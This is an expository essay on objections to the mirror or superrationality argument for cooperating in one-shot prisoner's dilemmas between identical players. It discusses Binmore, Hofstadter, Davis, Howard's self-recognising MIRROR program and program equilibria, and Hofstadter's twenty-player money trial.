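# Objections to mirror reasoning in games between identical rational agents

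## The argument that identical players should cooperate

The mirror argument concerns two players who think alike and must each choose without seeing the other's choice. According to the argument, they will choose alike because they think alike, so each should pick the act that is best if both pick it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that act is cooperation. In standard game theory, however, a rational player who plays the game only once never cooperates.

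The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls this argument the fallacy of the twins. Its defenders think it is sound and that game theorists have missed it. The dispute has been hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by "alike" and partly because critics disagree about where the argument fails. Here, a twin is a player who shares one's preferences, information and way of reasoning, and a copy is a twin that runs the same program.

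### Two games and their payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects, held in separate cells, a lighter sentence for confessing. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, yet if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

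Binmore also has a version without the prison, which makes the numbers easier to follow. Alice and Bob each have a pot of money, from which they can either give the other player $2 or take $1 for themselves. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

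The second game is the stag hunt, which goes back to a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. Two hunters agree to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, but once they have separated each can drop the plan and catch a hare alone. Binmore gives it these payoffs:

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Alice hunts hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much a player wants each outcome. John von Neumann, who founded game theory, showed how to measure them by the risks a person will take. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 100, an outcome is worth 75 to Alice if she would trade it for a lottery ticket only if the ticket had at least a 75% chance of the best outcome and otherwise gave the worst. Her utilities therefore already include any concern she has for Bob. If both players cared only about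 the sum of their winnings, mutual cooperation in the first game would be worth 4 to each, a mismatch 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would then be the obvious choice, so there would be no dilemma.

Expected utility is the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* to her, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1, whatever *p* is. In the stag hunt, if *p* is the probability that Bob hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 5*p* and hunting hare is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Stag has the higher expected utility only if *p* is above two-thirds, which is why hare counts as the safer choice.

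One act strictly dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because Alice gets 3 instead of 2 if Bob cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Neither act dominates in the stag hunt, where Alice wants to do whatever Bob does.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both players hunt stag, another in which both hunt hare, and a third in which each independently hunts stag with probability two-thirds. Binmore argues for caring about equilibria by imagining a book that sets out how rational players should play every game. If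 everyone knew and trusted the book, and it recommended anything but an equilibrium, at least one player would have a reason to disobey it.

Game theorists usually also assume common knowledge of rationality: both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. The prisoner's dilemma barely needs this assumption because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player with a dominant act has to know only her own payoffs. The assumption matters more if we cut Bob's reward for defecting alone from 3 to 1. He would then rather cooperate if Alice does. But if he knows that Alice is rational, he can work out that she will defect, so he defects too.

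In games with several equilibria, common knowledge of rationality may not be enough to determine what the players will do. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes two friends who want to meet but must each pick a party without consulting the other. Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. Common knowledge of rationality seems consistent with a meeting at either party, and even with a missed meeting, unless each friend can also replicate the other's reasoning. The textbook needs the same extra assumption to show that rational players will reach the equilibrium in some games that have only one. Orthodox game theory therefore also relies on the idea that a player can reason her way to the other's conclusion, though for a different purpose than the mirror argument does.

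### The argument step by step

For the prisoner's dilemma, the argument goes like this:

1. The two players are alike and face the same problem.
2. Players who are alike and face the same problem will choose alike.
3. So only two outcomes can occur: both cooperate, or both defect.
4. Each player prefers mutual cooperation, which pays 2, to mutual defection, which pays 1.
5. So each player should cooperate.

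Binmore states the argument in much the same way, but he combines the first two steps into the claim that two rational people with the same problem must choose the same action. "The same problem" has to include the payoffs, because two people who reason identically from different payoffs can choose different actions. The payoff table must therefore look the same from each player's position.

The argument conflicts with dominance reasoning at step 3. To show that defection dominates, one compares 3 with 2 if Bob cooperates and 1 with 0 if he defects. Each comparison uses a cell in which the players act differently. Step 3 removes those cells, leaving only mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 2, and mutual defection, with a payoff of 1. Step 3 also changes the expected utility calculation. The usual method gives Bob the same probability of cooperating whichever act Alice is considering. Someone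 who accepts step 3 sets that probability at 1 when Alice considers cooperating and at 0 when she considers defecting. Most of the dispute is about whether Alice is entitled to do that.

Step 5 also relies on the unstated assumption that Alice's choice settles which of the two remaining outcomes will occur. The earlier steps establish only that the choices will match. The assumption may be harmless, at least for some kinds of twin, but it needs a separate argument.

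The stag hunt version has the same five steps, with payoffs of 5 and 2 in place of 2 and 1, and its conclusion is that both players should hunt stag. This is much less provocative than the conclusion for the prisoner's dilemma, because hunting stag is not dominated and both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium. A person could consistently accept the mirror argument in the stag hunt, where following it means choosing one equilibrium over another, and reject it in the prisoner's dilemma, where following it means leaving the only equilibrium.

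People often confuse the argument with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which Binmore paraphrases as doing what you wish everybody would do. He lists the two as separate fallacies. Kant's principle applies whether or not anybody else follows it, but the mirror argument depends on a prediction about the other player. If Alice has good reason to think that Bob will not match her, the argument gives her no reason to cooperate.

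### Rapoport and Hofstadter

In a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, Binmore credits the psychologist Anatol Rapoport with inventing an argument that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is rational, which Binmore calls the Symmetry Fallacy. The attribution deserves some caution, because in Rapoport's essay *Prisoner's Dilemma* the prisoners' likeness leads them not to cooperate. One prisoner works through the dominance argument and decides to confess. The other, being in the same situation, reasons the same way, and both go to prison for three years when they could have served one.

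Rapoport calls their conduct individually rational and collectively irrational, and he looks to trust for a solution. An agreement to stay silent would not be enough, since each prisoner would have the same reason to break it as he had to confess without it. They avoid this outcome only if both are trustworthy and each trusts the other. They then need no agreement, because each can be convinced that both will do what is best for both. This is close to the mirror argument, but it relies on the prisoners' characters rather than on shared logic.

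The shared logic comes from *Metamagical Themas* (1985), by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. The book reprints his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, which he wrote after putting a twenty-player version of the dilemma to his friends. He argues that if reasoning alone dictates an answer, every ideal reasoner will reach it independently, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Hofstadter thinks that denying this about the dilemma makes reasoning a matter of taste. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect, which he calls the crux. The remaining question is which of those two outcomes is better for the individual.

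He calls players who reason this way superrational, and defines the term recursively, so that superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. Common knowledge of rationality is also recursive, but it is a weaker condition. An ordinary rational player looks for the best reply to whatever the other player might do, and may then notice that a twin would have found the same reply. A superrational player takes it as given that the other reasons as she does before she looks for the best act.

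Hofstadter also checks whether superrational players could do better by rolling dice. If each cooperates with the same probability *p*, using separate dice, then with the payoffs above each can expect 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 + *p*. That is highest when *p* is 1, so they should cooperate for certain. His own payoffs give a different formula but the same answer. In the stag hunt the expected payoff is 2 + 3*p*², which is also highest when *p* is 1. If players can use dice, however, step 3 needs rewording, because players with the same strategy can still act differently by chance.

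### Three kinds of likeness

Hofstadter moves between several kinds of likeness in the column, and an objection that is serious for one kind can be weak for another.

Two ideally rational strangers have nothing in common except their rationality and the problem in front of them, so step 2 rests entirely on the claim that reason singles out one answer. It does in long division, but not always in games. In the example of the two parties, each friend could hold a belief about the other that breaks no rule of rationality, and they could still end up in different places. Even where reason does single out an act, the strangers' likeness does not reveal which act it is, just as the schoolchildren know in advance that their answers will agree but still have to do the division.

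Two people can also make the same choice because they have the same psychology. Hofstadter imagines a county in New Hampshire and another in California that repeatedly vote alike in national elections. Neither electorate influences the other, and neither has to reason well. They vote alike because similar pressures act on similar people. This similarity comes in degrees, and it extends to prejudices and mistakes as well as good arguments. A player also seems able to accept this similarity and still defect. Scott Buresh, one of the friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and then defected because that paid best against such a group.

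Hofstadter thinks that Buresh stopped reasoning too early, and he illustrates this with a story about a friend called Jane. You and Jane have the same taste in music, and there are two concerts on the same night. You plan to go to the better one and would love to hear her report on the other. But the shared taste that makes her report worth having will also lead her to the concert you chose. Buresh used his own inclinations as a model of everyone else's but left his final calculation out of the model. If the others were as similar to him as he supposed, they would have made that calculation too. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that Buresh should have expected more defectors, and he would still have defected against them.

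Two copies of one program give the same output for the same input, provided that the program uses no random device, so matching does not depend on a theory of rationality or on a resemblance between people. Some of the strategies in Rapoport's essay involve rolling a die, and two copies with separate dice could easily diverge. In Axelrod's computer tournaments, contestants submitted programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played against all the others and against a copy of itself. Rapoport's entry, TIT FOR TAT, opened by cooperating and then repeated the other player's last move, so two copies of it cooperated in every round. Two copies of a program that always defects would match just as reliably and receive 1 each per round. Of the three kinds of likeness, this one gives the firmest guarantee of matching, but it does not require the players to be rational.

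### Where the objections attach

Different critics stop the argument at different steps:

- Step 1, that the players are alike and face the same problem: Binmore objects that if their likeness forces the two choices to coincide, the players are not choosing independently, and the game is no longer the prisoner's dilemma.
- Step 2, that they will choose alike: two rational players may match simply because both do whatever is rational. It does not follow that Bob would have acted differently if Alice had.
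- Step 3, that only matching outcomes can occur: if Alice's choice is that predictable, it is unclear whether she still has two acts to choose between.
- Step 4, that each prefers mutual cooperation: nobody disputes this in the prisoner's dilemma, but there are games in which the best matching outcome is risky to aim for, and others in which matching harms both players.
- Step 5, that each should cooperate: causal decision theorists, who recommend the act whose expected causal effects are best, object that Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's and that defecting still pays her 1 more.

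## The objection that the twins are playing a different game

Binmore's main complaint about the mirror argument is that it correctly analyses a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. He says that players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, unlike twins who are bound to make the same choice. Cooperating might well be right in the twins' game, but we could learn nothing about the prisoner's dilemma from that.

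### The fallacy of the twins

In *Game Theory*, Binmore starts with a case in which the argument works. Suppose Alice and Bob are identical twins whose genes fix how they behave, and we want to know which behaviour would best promote their biological fitness. A gene for cooperating (which Binmore calls "dove") gives each twin 2, and a gene for defecting ("hawk") gives each twin 1, so cooperating is better. But the only thing to settle is which gene the twins carry, so Binmore treats the case as a one-player game.

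Binmore thinks the mirror argument fails when its defenders extend it to two rational people. The argument assumes that Bob will do the same as Alice whichever act she picks. But one of the two acts is irrational, and Bob is rational, so he won't follow her if she picks it. His objection is about what Bob would do if Alice chose differently, and it would be just as strong whatever we called the game.

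A defender might make the weaker claim that the twins will probably match. Binmore replies that any correlation between their choices means they aren't choosing independently, and so aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a very strict standard. Two strangers who grew up in the same town may be slightly more likely to choose alike than two who didn't, but hardly anyone would conclude that people from the same town can't play a prisoner's dilemma.

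Binmore gives other reasons for rejecting cooperation elsewhere. In *Playing Fair* (1994), as discussed in Lehtinen (2011), *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, he argues that one act has a higher payoff than another, by definition, if the player would choose it when both are available. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that when he misbehaved as a child, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He would silently reply that he wasn't everybody, and he saw no reason to care what would happen if his behaviour affected anyone else, since it wasn't going to. He finds the same mistake in Kant and in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to one man in danger of death, it would recommend it to all men.

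The childhood reply requires only that one person's behaviour has no effect on anyone else's, which is a much weaker and more plausible condition than the absence of all correlation. The 2015 chapter also grants that what everybody is doing can sometimes be a very good reason to do the same. Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else is an example.

### Correlated signals

Game theory already allows for some kinds of correlation. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, each player sees a signal before choosing, and the signals may be correlated. A scheme assigns an act to each signal, and neither player can gain by departing from it as long as the other follows it. Suppose the two friends who want to meet at a party both see the same coin land, and go to party A on heads and party B on tails. They always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither wants to ignore the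 coin, because the other is following it.

Binmore points out that this can't rescue cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A signal can change Alice's opinion of what Bob will do, but defecting is worth 1 more to her on any opinion, so she gains by ignoring a signal to cooperate. So the only correlated equilibrium is one in which both players defect on every signal. (In the book's own sentence on this point, the dominated act is "hawk". This must be a slip for "dove", since Binmore shows earlier in the book that hawk is the dominant act.)

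His point rules out basing the mirror argument on shared information alone. However, we held Bob's behaviour fixed when we calculated whether Alice gains by ignoring her signal. A defender of the mirror argument would say that we can't do that with a twin, because a twin who saw the same signal would ignore it too. The calculation is correct if Bob's act stays the same when Alice's changes, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

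### Voters who think alike

Binmore finds a version of the twins fallacy in the claim that every vote counts. If a vote counts only when it changes the result, a vote almost never counts. He imagines a state with a million voters in the 2000 US presidential election, 5% of them undecided. The decided voters favour Bush over Gore by 51% to 49%, and the undecided voters lean towards Gore just enough to leave Bush ahead by 500 votes on average. Even if these conditions recurred every four years, Binmore says, any one vote would change the result only once in 8,000 years. If the undecided voters split like the decided ones, it would do so once in 20 billion billion years. If the 50,000 undecided voters decide independently, the odds are even longer than Binmore's figures in both cases.

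The pundits answer that Alice should count the votes of everyone who thinks and feels as she does. If she has 10,000 such soul mates, what matters is how often fewer than 10,000 votes decide an election, and that happens fairly often. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions the same argument in a conditional form, that voting would be rational if it made it necessary that a large group of similar citizens voted too.

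Binmore replies that the soul mates' decisions about whether to vote won't change if Alice stays at home and watches television. He still thinks voting can be worthwhile, for the same sort of reason that football fans shout advice at their televisions even though they don't expect to affect the match.

This seems a good reply, but it differs from the one he gives about the prisoner's dilemma. Here he grants that the voters think alike, which presumably makes them likely to turn out together, and denies only that one of them affects the others. He doesn't say that people whose decisions are correlated can't take part in an election. If 10,000 like-minded people can vote in an election, it's hard to see why two like-minded people can't play a prisoner's dilemma.

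### What the game requires

When Binmore says that the players choose independently, he could mean at least three things:

- Causal independence: nothing Alice does affects what Bob does.
- Probabilistic independence: learning what Alice did would not change the probability that Bob cooperated.
- Logical independence: the facts about how the players are made and what they know leave all four combinations of acts possible.

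Two choices can be causally independent without being probabilistically or logically independent. Hofstadter's two counties, which vote alike because similar pressures act on similar people, are causally but not probabilistically independent. It is still logically possible for them to vote differently. Two copies of a program that uses no random device, running on separate machines with the same input, are also causally independent, but it isn't logically possible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

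The payoff table doesn't require any of the three. It shows the players' payoffs in each cell, not how likely each cell is. The rules of a simultaneous game do require causal independence. If Bob could see Alice's move before choosing, he could plan a separate reply to each of her acts. He would then have four strategies instead of two, and we would need a larger table.

Stalnaker (1996) argues in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that causal independence doesn't imply probabilistic independence. The structure of a game guarantees that one player's choice can't influence the other's, but a third party might still rationally treat the first player's choice as evidence about the second's. Stalnaker credits this point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and thinks that anyone who rules out such evidence in general is confusing causal with evidential reasoning. He is talking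 about an onlooker, so it doesn't follow that Alice can use her own choice as evidence while she is still making it. But his point does show that players' choices can be correlated without breaking the rules of the game.

The objection also depends on whether the correlation between the twins' choices belongs to the game or to the players' beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes Stalnaker comparing other people's acts to chance events and natural disasters, which are facts about an uncertain world that a player has beliefs about. On this view, a link between Alice's choice and Bob's is something Alice has beliefs about. Two people can have different beliefs about the other player while playing the same game.

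Binmore has a better case for requiring logical independence, since the rules allow each player to choose either act whatever the other does. If Alice and Bob are copies, two of the four cells can never occur. But the rules of a game often allow things that particular players will never do. Two chess programs that always open by advancing the king's pawn are still playing chess, even though they can never reach many legal positions. Similarly, on the orthodox solution of the prisoner's dilemma, rational players defect, so if both players are certain to be rational, three of the four cells can never occur. Game theorists still regard these players as being in a prisoner's dilemma.

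So causal independence is the only one of the three that the rules require, and twins in separate rooms have it.

### Payoffs as revealed preferences

Binmore could reply that the payoffs alone settle what Alice should do. In his view, we assign payoffs based on what a player would choose. We give Alice 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with one because she would defect if she knew that Bob had cooperated. We give her 1 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating with one because she would also defect if she knew that he had defected. Since she would defect whatever she learned about Bob's choice, she will also defect without learning it if she is consistent. If she cooperates, we must have written down the wrong payoffs.

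Lehtinen agrees that rational players defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but he rejects this argument for it. He points out that Binmore himself separates modelling a game from analysing it. The modeller must put everything that motivates the players into the payoffs, and the analyst must not change the game after that. Lehtinen argues that Binmore breaks this rule when he asks what a player would do if he already knew the other's choice, since neither player knows this during the game. If we can appeal to choices that the players don't face, we could just as well ask them to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they would choose mutual cooperation.

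Lehtinen thinks it is also impossible to infer the payoffs from what the players do in the game itself, because we see only the outcome they reach, and they never choose directly among all four outcomes. He concludes that players defect because they prefer the outcomes that defecting gives them, and that the dominance argument, not the meaning of the word "payoff", makes defection rational.

His criticism of Binmore matters more when Bob is a twin than when he is a stranger. Once Alice learns what Bob did, she knows something he didn't know when he chose, so she no longer has the same reason to expect their choices to match. Even two copies of a program can give different outputs if one has an extra input. Binmore's method therefore measures Alice's preferences in situations where mirror reasoning does not apply. This seems a good way to find out how much she wants each outcome, and it means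 that the payoffs are still 3, 2, 1 and 0 when she faces a twin. But she needs a further reason to think that she should choose the same way before learning Bob's choice as she would after. Dominance reasoning is supposed to provide that reason, but defenders of the mirror argument deny that it does when the other player is a twin.

### Whether a new name helps

Suppose we let Binmore reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games without correlation. Alice still has a twin in the next room, the same two acts and the same payoffs, and she still has to choose. Knowing that she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't help her. If anything, it takes away the standard argument for defecting, which was about prisoner's dilemmas. Binmore says that if the twins match perfectly, she is in a one-player game and should cooperate. He doesn't say what game she is in if they match nine times in ten.

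We can make one by writing a mirror into the rules. Suppose that once Alice and Bob have chosen, a referee spins a wheel and, with probability *q*, replaces Bob's choice with a copy of Alice's. If *q* is three-quarters, Alice's expected payoffs are:

| | Bob chooses to cooperate | Bob chooses to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Alice defects | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now gives Alice a higher payoff whatever Bob chooses, as it does for any *q* above one-half. This really is a different game, and a causal decision theorist would tell her to cooperate in it, because her choice often determines what Bob ends up doing.

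Twins in separate rooms have no referee. They match because of what they had in common before either of them chose. Matches might be equally frequent in both situations, but Alice can affect Bob's act only when there is a referee. This difference matters most to critics of the mirror argument, and saying that neither situation is a prisoner's dilemma hides it.

### Genetic twins

Biologists study games with something like a mirror when they study cooperation between relatives. Bill Hamilton explained such cooperation by counting a gene's effects on a relative's offspring as well as on one's own. He weighted the relative's offspring by the degree of relationship, which is 1 for an identical twin, one-half for a full sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. In Binmore's example, a mutation causes a woman to have one fewer child and her sister to have four more. The total effect is −1 + ½ × 4 =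 1, so the gene gains overall.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Hamilton's rule therefore favors cooperating if twice the degree of relationship is more than 1. For full siblings, whose degree of relationship is 1/2, the gain and loss are exactly equal. For identical twins, whose degree is 1, the gain is twice the loss. Each twin counts the other's payoff in full, so both value an outcome by the total payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Binmore calls this game the Prisoner's Delight, because cooperating is now the dominant act.

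He uses this table for behaviour that the twins learn, and the one-player game for behaviour that their genes determine. Both favour cooperation, but for different reasons. In the Prisoner's Delight, Alice should cooperate even if she is sure that Bob will defect, because she counts his gain as her own and so gets 3 rather than 2. In the one-player game, neither twin has to care about the other, and cooperation wins only because the twins are bound to match.

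The one-player game is therefore closer to the mirror argument, but no one in it reasons about a twin. Nestlings with a gene for cooperating do well because their twins carry it too, so the gene spreads. A person deciding what to do isn't in the same position as a gene, and it would take a further argument to show that she should choose as if she were.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

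Howard wanted to model the mirror argument without assuming that the players were rational or getting into questions about free will. He replaced the players with computer programs and imagined a tournament with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Several copies of each program enter, and every player meets every other player once. The programs can't recognise individual opponents, but each receives the text of its opponent's program before it moves. Howard credits the idea to Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (single numbers that each encode a whole program) written on their foreheads.

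If two programs each use the other's text to simulate it, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Howard's solution, MIRROR, avoids simulation by cooperating if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Suppose five copies of MIRROR enter, along with five copies of a program that always defects. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of its four games against other copies and 1 from each of the other five, for a total of 13.

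Howard uses a standard trick from mathematical logic to let a program compare the opponent's text with its own without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is that passage again in quotation marks. Howard's appendix has a working version in BASIC. Just before publication, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

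Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, so there is no proper game between them. He replies that a program could check only the part of the opponent's text that deals with the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other way, including their memories of past games. He concludes that they are separate individuals, as human twins are. This conclusion seems right, but it doesn't answer Binmore's point about independence, because the shared part still determines both moves.

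Howard's result doesn't depend on likeness, though. He notes that one could write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. He also describes a program on a fast computer that works out what a slower opponent will do and then does the same. The slower program does best to cooperate with it, although the two aren't twins. In these cases, as with MIRROR, one player's move depends on the text of the other player's program. Each programmer can therefore influence how the opponent will play, which prisoners in separate cells can't do.

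If the only programs available are MIRROR and one that always defects, the programmers are playing this game:

| | Bob submits MIRROR | Bob submits a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Alice submits MIRROR | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Alice submits a defector | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Submitting MIRROR never gives a programmer a lower payoff than submitting a defector, and it gives a higher one if the other programmer also submits MIRROR. Two MIRRORs are also a Nash equilibrium when the programmers can submit any program, because MIRROR defects against every other program, leaving its opponent with a payoff of at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz later named this kind of pair a program equilibrium.

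Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. Program equilibria can produce any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than 1, the amount a player can secure by defecting. So Howard shows that cooperation can be stable among programs that read each other, but he doesn't establish Hofstadter's claim that reason requires superrational players to cooperate.

MIRROR is also fragile, because an extra space in one line makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, generalises MIRROR to a program that recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. Other designs don't compare texts. One cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The small chance of cooperating outright eventually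 ends the chain of simulations. Another looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, two such programs will cooperate with each other.

Binmore can accept all of this, and he discusses a game with the same structure. In his Film Star Game, players openly commit to one of two dispositions, CLINT or JOHN. A CLINT player cooperates only with someone who displays the same commitment, and a JOHN player always defects. CLINT does at least as well as JOHN whatever the other player picks, and two players who pick it will cooperate. Binmore says this shows only that it is rational to pick CLINT in the Film Star Game. He doubts that real people can bind themselves in this way or read one another's faces well enough, but programs with readable text don't have either problem. He also uses self-recognition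 in biology, writing in his review of Axelrod that for cooperation to evolve in the repeated game, a mutant need only be able to recognise a copy of itself.

Binmore can also accept cooperation between genetic twins, because either the gene is the only player or each twin's payoffs already include the other's gains. Defecting isn't a dominant act in either case. He can likewise accept that a programmer who has to write one program for two machines that can't read each other's text should make it cooperate, since her choice fixes both moves. His objection applies only when one of the two players, choosing for herself alone, reasons as though she were the programmer.

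## From choosing alike to one choice depending on the other

Suppose that the twins Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, really can play a prisoner's dilemma, and that they are certain to choose alike. Alice still can't conclude that she should cooperate. She needs a reason to think that they will both cooperate rather than both defect, and a reason to think that Bob's choice would be different if hers were, and neither follows from the fact that they will choose alike.

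### Matching is compatible with defecting

"We will choose alike" is true of two of Hofstadter's superrational players, who both cooperate and get 2 each, but it is also true of two orthodox game theorists, who both defect and get 1 each.

Critics also accuse the mirror argument of circularity. According to step 2, rational players choose alike because each does whatever is rational, so we have to know which act is rational before we can work out what they will both do. Alice can use dominance reasoning to conclude that she should defect before she has any opinion about Bob. When she does think about Bob, she can infer from his likeness to her that he will defect too, but this doesn't change what she should do.

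A defender can reply that this objection depends on taking the two ideas in a particular order. Besides dominance and equilibrium, Howard gives a third argument for defecting: it guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might yield 0. If we rule out the mismatched outcomes first, as step 3 does, dominance and equilibrium reasoning have nothing left to compare, and the third argument favours cooperating, which now guarantees 2.

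Hofstadter first rules out the outcomes in which the players choose differently, then asks which matching outcome is better for the individual. His comparison with long division doesn't support this second step, because people don't divide 507 by 13 by asking which answer would be best for everyone. He could correctly reply that decisions differ from sums because a rational act is supposed to serve the player's interests. But the payoff from mutual cooperation is a reason for Alice to cooperate only if her cooperating would be accompanied by Bob's.

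Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares self-reference in decisions to the self-reference that leads to paradoxes about truth. We can consistently call the sentence "This sentence is true" either true or false, but it gives us no reason to prefer one over the other. Likewise, "The rational act is the one that rational players choose" is consistent with either act and gives no reason to prefer one. Hofstadter calls his own solution a benign circle of logic, and says that a player convinced of her answer should expect others to share it, whether the answer is to cooperate or to defect.

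### Davis's defence

The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version of the mirror argument in 1977 and again in 1985. Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, says Davis tried to show that under certain conditions reason prescribes cooperation even when the players meet only once. The economist Giacomo Bonanno (2015), in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites Davis as thinking that the symmetry of the game can justify the belief that Bob will cooperate if Alice cooperates and defect if she defects.

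A defence of this kind does not have to assume which act is rational. Alice considers two hypotheses, that cooperation is rational for anyone in her position and that defection is. Bob is in the same position and is just as rational, so they both cooperate under the first hypothesis, which gives her 2, and both defect under the second, which gives her 1. She can work this out without knowing which hypothesis is true.

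Alice would be better off if reason prescribed cooperation, but that doesn't show that it does. We would need a further principle, perhaps that if a theory of rationality has to give both players the same advice, the correct theory is the one whose advice serves them better. This is a sensible test for someone writing rules for both players, but Alice is choosing only for herself.

Critics also argue that cooperation is unstable. Suppose Alice accepts the argument and comes to believe that Bob will cooperate. Defecting would then get her 3 instead of 2. Hofstadter replies that whatever tempts her will also tempt Bob, so she can't expect to find a cooperator to exploit. But if she now expects Bob to defect, defecting still gets her more, 1 instead of 0. The reply leads her back to cooperation only if her expectation about Bob depends on the act she is considering, so it works only for someone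 who already accepts that dependence.

### Whether reason gives one answer

Even if Hofstadter is right that a valid argument must compel everybody who follows it, there may be no valid argument for one act over the other. Both acts might be rationally permissible, as both options seem to be when two friends each have to pick a party.

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialises in logic, called the dilemma a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect, because he did better that way. Hofstadter protested that Wolf couldn't deny that there was a rational answer and then derive one. But Wolf may not have contradicted himself. He could have meant that reason doesn't settle what other people will do, and that defecting pays more whatever they do.

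Whether there is one answer also depends on what we mean by "rational". Bonanno calls a choice rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, the followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping acted rationally when they sold their homes to publicise his prediction that the Rapture would take place on May 21, 2011. People with the same preferences can rationally choose differently if their beliefs differ.

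If every player believes that the other's act wouldn't change with her own, the prisoner's dilemma has a unique rational act, which is defection. If players may instead believe that it would change, one rational player may hold that belief and cooperate while another doesn't and defects. This objection is weaker for twins than for two ideally rational strangers, because twins have the same information and reason in the same way, and so should end up with the same beliefs.

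### Hofstadter's trial

Hofstadter tested his friends' reasoning with real money, which *Scientific American* provided. He wrote to twenty of them and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), a choice that would count against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all of them defected. The letter told them to maximise their own winnings rather than try to beat the others, and not to consult anyone. It asked them to telephone with an answer and a short explanation on the day it arrived.

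Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43, made up of $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors. Each cooperator earned $15. The defectors would have earned more if everybody had cooperated, but a defector who switched alone would have earned only $18. A cooperator who switched alone would have earned $39.

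Several defectors gave a version of the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but he couldn't see how his choice would affect anyone else's. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes didn't use the mirror argument either. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred being cheated to cheating, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Dennett and Brenner evidently cared about something besides the money, so the dollar amounts weren't their full payoffs.

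The trial doesn't show what ideal reasoners would do. In his letter, Hofstadter told the players that they were all about equally bright, but not that they were all rational or that everyone had been told so. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying this. Still, the result does count against treating intelligent players who face the same problem as if they were twins. Only 106 of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty players, or about 56%, made the same choice.

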